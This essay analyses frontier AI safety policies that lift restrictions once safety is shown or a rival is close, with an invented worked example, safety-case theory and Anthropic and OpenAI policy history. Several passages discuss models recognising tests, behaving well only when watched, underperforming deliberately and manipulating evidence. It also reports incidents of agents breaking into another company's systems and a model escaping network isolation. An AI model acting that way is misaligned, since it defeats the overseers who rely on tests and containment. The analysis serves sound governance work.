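# Rules that allow dangerous AI development once safety is shown or a rival is close

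## The problem these rules address and their two conditions

Some companies that build advanced AI systems have promised to hold back any system that could help cause mass harm until they have protections in place, and researchers have proposed turning such promises into law. A restriction is a duty to delay or limit the training, internal use or release of a system. A trigger is any fact or event that changes what a developer may or must do under the rule. A safety condition is a trigger that lifts the restriction once the developer has shown that the risk is acceptably low. A rival condition is a trigger that changes the developer's duties because of a competitor's capabilities or safeguards. It usually loosens them, on the reasoning that holding back achieves little when someone else has the same capability or soon will, but it can also require the developer to slow down.

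Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described the problem behind both conditions. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but if it moves too slowly, someone less cautious may develop dangerous AI first.

### One developer under three rules

Suppose that Alder, a frontier developer (a company working at or near the highest AI capability yet reached), has just finished training a model. Its testers find that the model can guide a person with a college education and no specialist training through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. Alder had written down in advance that this ability would count as a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which a restriction or a stronger safeguard begins to apply. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a system, such as filters against misuse, monitoring of users, and protection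 of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Alder's safeguards are not ready, because outside testers can get around its filters in an afternoon and its engineers need nine months to fix that.

Alder has a six-month lead over a competitor, Birch, which will reach the same capability at the end of that time. Birch intends to release its model as soon as it does, with almost no safeguards.

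An unconditional ban on models past the threshold keeps Alder's model off the market permanently, no matter how much its filters improve or what Birch does.

If the rule has only a safety condition, Alder waits nine months and then presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) groups such arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Alder's own tests have ruled out an inability argument, so it has to argue something else, for instance that its controls would stop the harm. Birch sells a dangerous model from month six to month nine, while Alder has nothing comparable to sell.

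Adding a rival condition lets Alder release earlier, with whatever safeguards it has by then. How much earlier depends on how the condition is worded. If the rule requires a rival to have reached the capability, Alder must wait until month six. If it only requires a rival to be within three months of the capability, Alder may release at month three, when nobody else has such a model.

| Rule | Month 3 | Month 6 (Birch releases) | Month 9 (Alder's safeguards pass) |
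|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional ban | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Safety condition only | Hold | Hold | May release |
| Safety condition, or a rival that has the capability | Hold | May release | May release |
| Safety condition, or a rival within three months of it | May release | May release | May release |

The argument for the rival condition depends on how one counts risk. Suppose Alder's model, released with weak safeguards, would by itself create a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. (All the figures here are invented.) That is its absolute risk, which doesn't depend on what other developers do. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. At month three there are no such systems, so the marginal risk is also 2 percentage points. After month six most would-be attackers can already get what they want from Birch, so Alder's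 release might raise the total only from 2 percent to 2.3, a marginal risk of 0.3 points.

The policies in the last two rows of the table differ by only a few words, but one lets Alder add a little to a danger that already exists, while the other lets it introduce the danger three months before anyone else would have. Birch's safeguards also matter. If Birch had released its model behind filters that worked, attackers would have gained almost nothing from it, and Alder's marginal risk at month six would still be close to 2 points. A rival condition based only on capabilities would let Alder go ahead anyway.

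### The parts of a rule

Any such rule must specify what starts the restriction, what lifts it, what evidence counts, who decides, and what duties remain afterwards. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, addresses most of these questions. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to build them. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper.

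His extended example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and he pictures an actor with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Under this standard, Alder would have a problem from the day training ended, even before any release.

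The restriction should therefore start early. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, provided for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources that go into training. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would fail the test before it had the ability that worried the company. OpenAI's framework of the same year applied some duties as soon as the company forecast that a model would reach a given level. Both provisions reflect the fact that, as Pistillo (2025) puts it in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, company policies use capability levels as a proxy for risk, on the presumption that certain levels are intolerable without protective measures.

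These rules rarely lift every restriction at once. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. The company could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. It could therefore keep developing a model that scored high, but could not deploy it.

The ideal test of Alder's threshold would give novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group the same laboratory without the model, and see who makes the weapon. No one could responsibly run it. The Carnegie Endowment essay lists three substitutes, which are laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, trials in which a human expert plays the part of the future AI over a chat channel to find out which steps novices get stuck on, and question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology, the most common kind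 in 2024. The questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably no use as a weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be. The usual method for deciding whether to lift the restriction is red teaming, in which a team attacks the safeguards and approves them only if it fails to break them. None of these methods helps with a rival condition, because Alder would need facts about an unreleased model in another company's data centre.

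Under a voluntary policy, the company decides whether its own conditions hold, so Alder would be judging a question in which it has a large commercial stake. The early policies tried to reduce this conflict of interest by sending test results to the board and stating an intention to bring in outside auditors. Karnofsky thought the long-run success of if-then commitments would likely depend on a supply of qualified auditors and on regulation to back the commitments. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already considered going further, by licensing developers and giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers. It also proposes that developers keep monitoring what a model can do and how people use it after release, and respond to what they find. This makes sense because a safety case describes a model in a particular setting, and users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

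Rules that lift a restriction when a rival is close differ in the duties they leave in place. Karnofsky calls such provisions "escape clauses" and offers them as a partial remedy for a weakness he concedes in his own scheme, that incomplete enforcement may handicap responsible companies in a race. His short version would let a company stop adhering to its commitments if an actor outside them "is close to building more capable models than ours", and it leaves the company with no remaining duties. The Carnegie Endowment essay also quotes longer wording from METR, a nonprofit that works on evaluating AI systems. Under that wording, the company needs strong reason to think that other developers are moving forward with comparably dangerous models, and must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It might then continue development while seeking the US government's input and working with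 governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself. It would tell its employees, its board and the authorities outright that its scaling was no longer safe, and would be accountable for the decision.

The two versions could apply to Alder at different times. Birch is on course only to match Alder's model, so Karnofsky's short version would not apply until Birch was about to overtake Alder. If Alder has paused all development, that could happen soon after month six. METR's wording requires only comparable danger and a rival that is moving forward, conditions that could be met on the first day, but the company that invokes it must do a good deal more.

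Alder's lead could also vanish without any progress by Birch. Karnofsky points out that an actor willing to steal weights and run them with few precautions could gain an advantage over careful developers. Weak security at Alder could therefore create the situation in which a rival condition would excuse Alder from waiting.

### Where the two conditions came from

An early rival condition in AI was a promise of restraint, which OpenAI made in its 2018 Charter. The company was concerned that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI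 did. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

This clause and an escape clause have much the same trigger, a rival near the goal, but opposite effects. A clause like the Charter's would have Alder stop racing and lend its staff to Birch if Birch were close and careful, while an escape clause would let Alder continue if Birch were close and careless. A company could consistently adopt both if it could tell a careful rival from a careless one. The Charter doesn't specify who would judge this or by what test, so the decision would fall to OpenAI, which would have a strong commercial incentive to judge its rivals careless.

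Karnofsky's early essays come close to describing a regime with both conditions. In *Racing through a minefield* he imagined a restriction that depends on safety. Leading companies would commit not to build or deploy a system that was dangerous according to agreed tests, other companies would follow under soft pressure, and governments would later write similar principles into regulations and treaties. He added the rival condition in a footnote, which says that in theory a developer should deploy a system whenever holding it back would be riskier. That depends both on how safe its own system is and on how dangerous and imminent other people's are. He added that developers would easily persuade themselves that their own systems were the safer ones. The footnote is advice to someone making a decision, and it is hard to call it a rule because it has no threshold, standard of evidence or outside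 check.

Two months later, in *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky (2023) made the safety condition firmer by proposing that companies could commit not to build or deploy a system unless they can convincingly demonstrate that it is safe. He granted that "demonstrate" leaves a lot of room for judgment, but thought it would still help a lot to agree in advance on what evidence is not good enough. The essay includes a template with blanks for the ability that would make a system dangerous and the measures that would follow. It contains no rival condition, but it suggests that company commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write binding ones. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that would publish the first two policies of this kind. Of these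 essays, only the one from 2024 combines a safety condition with an explicit escape clause.

By then companies had begun to adopt the safety half. METR introduced the concept in 2023 with Karnofsky's help. Anthropic published its policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

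METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies as of that December. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both, and Cohere had neither. A safety condition does little unless there is a restriction for it to lift, and half of these companies lacked at least one of the two restrictions.

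Pistillo reports that critics of the existing restrictions complained of loosely defined thresholds, wide differences between companies, and too little for outsiders to verify. Reasonable observers could disagree, for example, about what OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" means. Pistillo cites British government guidance that thresholds should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Alder's threshold would not meet this standard, since its testers could disagree about what counts as "most of the work" of making a pathogen.

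Karnofsky did not dispute that the policies were unfinished. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace. That seems a fair defence of a young policy, so long as companies have time to iterate. But he had admitted in the Carnegie Endowment essay that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, no one should assume that if-then commitments would be developed enough to contain them.

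## Lifting a restriction by showing that a system is safe

To lift its restriction, Alder needs a safety case that explains how the measured ability relates to the harm people fear, which another test score would not do.

Engineers wrote safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces them to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where regulators used to check that a company had followed set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. In nuclear power and some other industries, regulators must now approve a safety case before granting a licence.

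### What goes into a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and sketch each part for an imaginary model.

The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An objective has to concern an outcome. Alder couldn't meet the objective by proving that it ran every test in its policy, since a developer can do that and still release a dangerous model.

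The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective. The imaginary developer claims that its model is too weak to cause serious harm, and divides this into smaller claims that the model lacks particular abilities. It must also defend the assumption, often left unstated in company policies, that a model below the chosen thresholds is safe.

Each claim needs evidence. The sketch lists test results with the scripts that produced them, the names and judgments of the experts who chose the limits, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release.

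The scope describes the model, the setting and the assumptions under which the case holds. Here, anyone with a free account can use the model online, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer also allows for a year of improvement in prompts and surrounding software, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the original training compute. Once changes exceed those limits, the developer must write a new case.

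Under the method in *Safety Cases*, the developer first describes the whole system, including the supporting software and the people who supervise it, and lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the weights leaving the server. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, splits the system into parts, and estimates the risk that each part alone causes one of those outcomes. Finally, it considers the parts together, since a filter and a monitor that each work well may miss the same problems.

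### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

A developer making an inability argument claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server. *Safety Cases* describes a method in which a red team lists the ways a user or the model might cause harm, then designs substitute tasks that anyone causing harm in those ways would have to be able to do. The developer then trains the model to succeed at these tasks. If it still fails, the developer infers that it could not cause the harm either. This inference holds only if the training drew out the model's ability and the red team is about as inventive as the model's future users. The second condition is hard to meet because users will build software around the model that testers never thought of.

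Alder can't make an inability argument, so it needs a control argument, which is that restrictions around the model prevent the harm it could otherwise cause. The red team assumes that some users, or the model itself, are trying as hard as they can to cause a catastrophe, and tests whether they would succeed. Alder's filters, account checks and monitoring all belong in this argument.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but claims that it reliably won't. The developer must test the model's behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and explain why that behaviour will last. Users may collectively try harder than the testers did to make the model misbehave, and a rare input that never came up in testing may trigger extremely harmful behaviour. The model might also be waiting for a good opportunity to do harm. According to *Safety Cases* (2024),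 ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

In a deference argument, AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe. The advisers' credibility depends on a trustworthiness argument, so a deference argument can't be stronger than the case for trusting them.

*Safety Cases* predicted that developers would move from inability arguments towards deference arguments as their models became more powerful. It rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three.

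### Who has to prove what

If a regulator had to prove that Alder's model was dangerous, Alder could sell it while the regulator gathered evidence. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring the developer to show that its activities keep specified risks below limits the regulator sets. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Ignorance would count against the developer, because a poorly understood system is itself a source of risk.

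This approach is modeled on nuclear regulation. In the United States, reactor designers must show that damage to the core would occur less than once in 10,000 years. This is a good precedent for who should have to prove safety, but a weaker one for how to prove it. Reactor engineers can estimate the risk from parts whose failures they have studied, but nobody has comparable records for a newly trained AI model.

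*Affirmative safety* suggests using evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training process, and about the company's information security, safety culture and emergency readiness. In 2024, the evidence about outputs was by far the most developed. The paper acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

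Companies adopted part of this reasoning. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced prespecified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its thresholds. Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests might miss emerging risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company plans, quotes a requirement to make an affirmative case about models that pursue misaligned goals. However, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

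The alternative to a safety case is a set of rules that state exactly what developers must do. Outsiders can check compliance with fixed rules more easily, and Buhl and colleagues grant that a reviewer relying on subjective judgment might approve a weak safety case. But rules go out of date, and experts don't yet know which precise steps would make a frontier system safe. Developers also know far more about their systems than regulators do, and only a few large companies would bear the cost of producing safety cases. These conditions favour safety cases for frontier AI, provided that competent people review them.

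### A misuse case in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose Alder's rule limits the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack to 0.1 percent. For small risks, the total is approximately

yearly risk ≈ attempts per year × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that a failure leads to catastrophe.

Alder expects 20 serious attempts a year. With its present filters, every attempt gets through, and Alder estimates that 1 in 1,000 of those would end in catastrophe. The absolute risk is therefore 2 percent (20 × 1 × 0.001), which is the figure Alder started with.

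Nine months later the new safeguards are ready. An outside red team makes 150 independent attempts to get past them, and all of them fail. If the safeguards failed 2 percent of the time, the chance of this result would be only about 5 percent (0.98^150 ≈ 0.048). Alder therefore uses 2 percent as a cautious estimate of the failure rate. The yearly risk falls to 20 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.04 percent, and Alder may release.

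The red team's result directly supports the 2 percent figure. The 1 in 1,000 estimate has much weaker support, because it comes only from a few experts' judgment of how many obstacles would remain for someone who had the model's full help. Alder must keep waiting if the right figure is higher than 1 in 400. At 1 in 200, for example, the risk would be 0.2 percent, which is twice the limit.

| Situation | Attempts | Safeguards fail | Failure leads to catastrophe | Yearly risk | Verdict at a 0.1% limit |
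|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present filters | 20 | 100% | 0.1% | 2% | Hold |
| New safeguards | 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.04% | May release |
| New safeguards, higher harm estimate | 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | Hold |
| New safeguards, ten tries per attacker | 20 | 18.3% | 0.1% | 0.37% | Hold |

Suppose Alder thinks that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 are equally likely. The average of the two gives a yearly risk of 0.12 percent, which is still over the limit. Alder can therefore give its preferred estimate a 50 percent chance of being right and still fail to meet the limit. That seems right if the burden of proof is on Alder.

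The last row of the table shows that the calculation also assumed each attacker tries only once. Someone who can make ten independent tries has about an 18 percent chance of getting through. Alder can defend the lower figure only if it detects a failed try and shuts the person out. The argument therefore depends on Alder's monitoring, and Alder needs evidence that the monitoring works.

Stricter limits quickly become impractical to verify by testing. With the same 20 attempts and the same harm estimate, a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 would require safeguards that fail no more than once in 2,000 attempts. To support that with the same confidence, the red team would need to make about 6,000 attempts without a single success. Under the limit of 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch, it would need about 600,000. A developer would have to combine several layers of protection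 and also prove that they fail independently.

Birch does not appear anywhere in this arithmetic, because the limit applies to absolute risk.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI word the condition

Neither company has adopted a limit like Alder's. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, describes the "strong argument" that a frontier developer should be able to make at each of four capability thresholds. The argument has to establish more as the danger grows.

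When a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once a model can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones, the argument must also cover well-resourced groups. If companies rely heavily on a system that could plausibly carry out sabotage, the developer must argue that the system won't do so in a way that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic accepts that this argument may at first be simple and rely on the system's limited abilities.

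Developers must make the most demanding safety argument for models that can automate AI research. A developer must account for threats from attackers backed by leading states and from its own employees, including the chief executive. It must also argue either that the models were not trained, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that they are unlikely for other reasons to cause a catastrophe on their own.

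The threshold for known weapons applies to Alder's model, and Alder's calculation would not be enough there because Anthropic's standard also covers harm from stolen weights. If thieves had a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights and a 5 percent chance of then causing a catastrophe, theft alone would use up the entire 0.1 percent limit.

These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to them unilaterally and unconditionally. It sets out separate plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do. It also expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic makes the strong argument a condition for its own development only in circumstances that depend on its competitors.

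OpenAI has changed when its safety standard applies more than it has changed the standard itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High for those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open new ones. A system at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is deployed, and a system at the Critical level also needs them during development.

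In late September 2026 OpenAI proposed a test that would come earlier and apply more widely. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

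*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account. The documentation covers how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

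| Standard | What the developer must show | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A "strong argument" against catastrophic harm, with a wider set of attackers at higher thresholds | At each capability threshold, as an industry recommendation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Before deployment for High; also during development for Critical |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Structured documentation, ideally a safety case | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues |

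### Why the stage matters

If Alder's rule restricted only release, the company could train its model, store it and let its staff use it without presenting a safety case. A release test gives Alder the most evidence about its model but comes too late to prevent theft of the weights or damage the model does while working for Alder.

OpenAI had reason to worry about the stages before a model's release. In July 2026, agents that it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Internal use had supplied evidence needed for a decision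 about release, but the company had to accept some risk to get it.

The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for stronger safeguards across all stages of training. The company was already applying something close to a safety condition. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs and tests produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also estimated that monitoring added 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

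Before a run, though, the developer has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. Alder could test smaller versions and forecast from them, but such a forecast would miss an unexpected jump in ability. A case for training therefore has to rely mostly on containment, meaning limits on what the model can reach, whatever it turns out to be able to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, follows this logic. During research the company relies more on isolation and monitoring, and it keeps frontier models off the live internet while they train. When employees begin to use a model for real work, and later when customers do, the company has to rely more on the model's good behaviour. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

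That arrangement covers a gap that narrower documents leave. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, applies to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to internal ones. A developer could satisfy either document and still have no safety case when its own staff begin using the model.

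### Where the evidence can fail

Words such as "strong" and "sufficiently" let whoever applies the rule decide what passes. Anthropic admits that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It defines what puts a model over its strictest threshold much more precisely than what safety argument is then good enough. A model crosses that threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, but no comparable number defines a strong argument. Anthropic responds that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and protections will be needed. That is partly fair, and Alder's example shows that a numerical limit can also conceal a guess. But the number in that example made it possible to see which guess mattered, which the words "strong argument" would not have done. *Safety Cases*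 recommends publishing guidelines on how assessors will judge a case and turning them into hard standards wherever possible, which would at least let developers know in advance what will fail.

A developer can also leave a danger out of its safety case, and reviewers may not notice. *Safety Cases* takes this criticism from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and cites a similar complaint in a report on the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. It proposes that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", with at least as much expert effort as went into the safety case. OpenAI's dissent report is a smaller version of the same idea, written by a colleague of the people who want the run to proceed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but worried about their reliance on lists of known problems. He did not think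 completing everything on those lists would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

A model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well only during tests, which would undermine a trustworthiness argument, or deliberately underperform, which would undermine an inability argument. *Affirmative safety* reported early signs of test recognition in 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic would not guarantee results for a technology that might increasingly "detect and manipulate testing". Test recognition weakens control arguments less, because the red team already assumes the worst about the model's intentions, though it still has to know what the model can do.

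The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's answer is to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that would block a run. This can catch only the recognition that developers can detect, and detecting it is easier when a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see that reasoning during training. In November it also proposed that the criteria for passing a first industry-wide capability limit focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

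*Affirmative safety* proposes a harder test. A developer would have to identify an unknown number of deceptive models in a group of perhaps a hundred, using only their internal workings, on inputs where they all behave identically. Success would be impressive evidence, but only about the kinds of deception that someone had thought to build into the group. Outside assessors may find other kinds. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four groups that OpenAI engaged in November, will examine whether training rewarded covert subversion and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

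Some of the evidence now comes from AI systems. OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine alerts, agents to repair flawed training tasks, and its strongest models to test its containment. People could not review that much activity without AI, but a flaw shared by the model under test and the model checking it could distort the result. Anthropic expects that AI systems may do much of the risk analysis at its threshold for automated research, so it recommends very high standards of evidence there and a careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. The OpenAI guidelines call for tamper-proof records and some human review of training data. Such records let a person check later what an agent did, but they can't establish that an AI reviewer interpreted it correctly. For that, a developer would need people to recheck a sample of the AI reviewer's conclusions, and it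 would have to include the error rate in its case for safety.

Even a sound safety case stops being valid when the system or its surroundings change. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Any safety case that assumed the model was completely isolated was no longer valid.

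*Safety Cases* proposes approving a system only for a fixed period and having auditors revoke approval if new evidence undermines the case. OpenAI's guidelines require a plan to pause every affected run when someone finds a flaw that undermines the case for safety. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This keeps the public record fairly current, but a report that may appear a month after the discovery can't restrict the model in the meantime. If Alder's filters stopped working in the tenth month, a safety condition would protect people only if the restriction returned that day.

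## Company rules that depend on what rivals do

The calculation in Alder's safety case did not account for Birch. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, have both written clauses that make their duties depend on other developers. To compare such clauses, readers need to know which fact about a rival triggers them, how certain the company must be of that fact, whether the clause loosens or tightens the company's duties, and which duties remain once it applies.

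### From an emergency exception to a general clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a very narrow condition about rivals. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help to do so. An ordinary competitor with a good model and poor filters would have fallen far short of this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, quotes the condition in a footnote.

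The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, covered ordinary competitors as well as malicious ones. If another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It could therefore act on a forecast, before the rival had passed the threshold. If it did lower them, Anthropic said it would also invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

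Both clauses were exceptions to a policy that otherwise required strong safeguards from Anthropic regardless of what anyone else did. Williams and Freund point out that the 2024 clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote, made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who had helped METR introduce the idea of such policies in 2023, led its development. Under the new version, Anthropic will keep a fairly modest group of the old commitments regardless of what its competitors do. These include the protections against misuse and theft it already had in place, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The more demanding commitments became recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop attackers with a state's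 resources from stealing model weights.

Williams and Freund observe that the new policy changed Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

The default matters most when Anthropic has too little information to determine whether one of its competitor scenarios applies. Anthropic concedes that this will happen in many cases, and that it will then have to use its best judgment. Under the 2024 policy, a company that knew too little to invoke the exception would have had to keep its strong safeguards, but under the present policy it has no duty to adopt them. If Anthropic knew everything about its competitors, it could end up with the same safeguards under either version.

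### When Anthropic must wait or catch up

Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix that its policy has included since version 3.0. In version 3.4, from July 2026, the appendix covers three scenarios, all of which add to Anthropic's duties. Anthropic no longer promises its stronger safeguards unconditionally, so the policy no longer needs an equivalent of the 2024 exception for them.

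The strictest commitment applies when Anthropic leads, meaning that it has developed a "highly capable" model, or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it does. The duty to delay also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy gives no length of time for "soon" or "significant lead", so it is unclear whether a lead of three months would count.

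Starting this duty also takes more certainty than ending it. Suppose Anthropic hears a credible rumour that a competitor is two months away from the same capability. The rumour may prevent the duty from starting, because the evidence of a lead is no longer clear, or end a duty that has already started, because Anthropic may stop believing that its lead is significant. Doubt about a competitor therefore favours going ahead either way. Anthropic could have made doubt favour waiting, with a duty that started when the company believed it was ahead and lasted until it had clear evidence that it wasn't.

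Another commitment applies when the competitors at the frontier are careful. Anthropic must have strong evidence that every competitor that has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and will delay development and deployment until it can do so. The condition is hard to meet, because Anthropic is released from the duty to match the careful companies if even one competitor is careless or has safeguards that Anthropic can't assess.

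Neither commitment covers the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which a careless competitor has a highly capable model or is about to build one, so the appendix requires no delay there. Anthropic still has its company plan, which includes keeping detailed logs of its AI development and publishing risk reports. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, its report must explain what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and how that affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

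The remaining scenario concerns a single better safeguard and can apply at any level of capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection against one of the risks it prioritises, and could adopt that protection at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime. This is the weakest of the three commitments but probably the easiest to trigger, since nobody has to forecast capabilities and companies have good reason to advertise safeguards that work.

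Anthropic may also pause when none of these scenarios applies. Readers had found version 3.0 unclear on this point, and Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April. Version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This is a statement of intent, and no fact about a model or a competitor would oblige Anthropic to act on it.

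### What "highly capable" means

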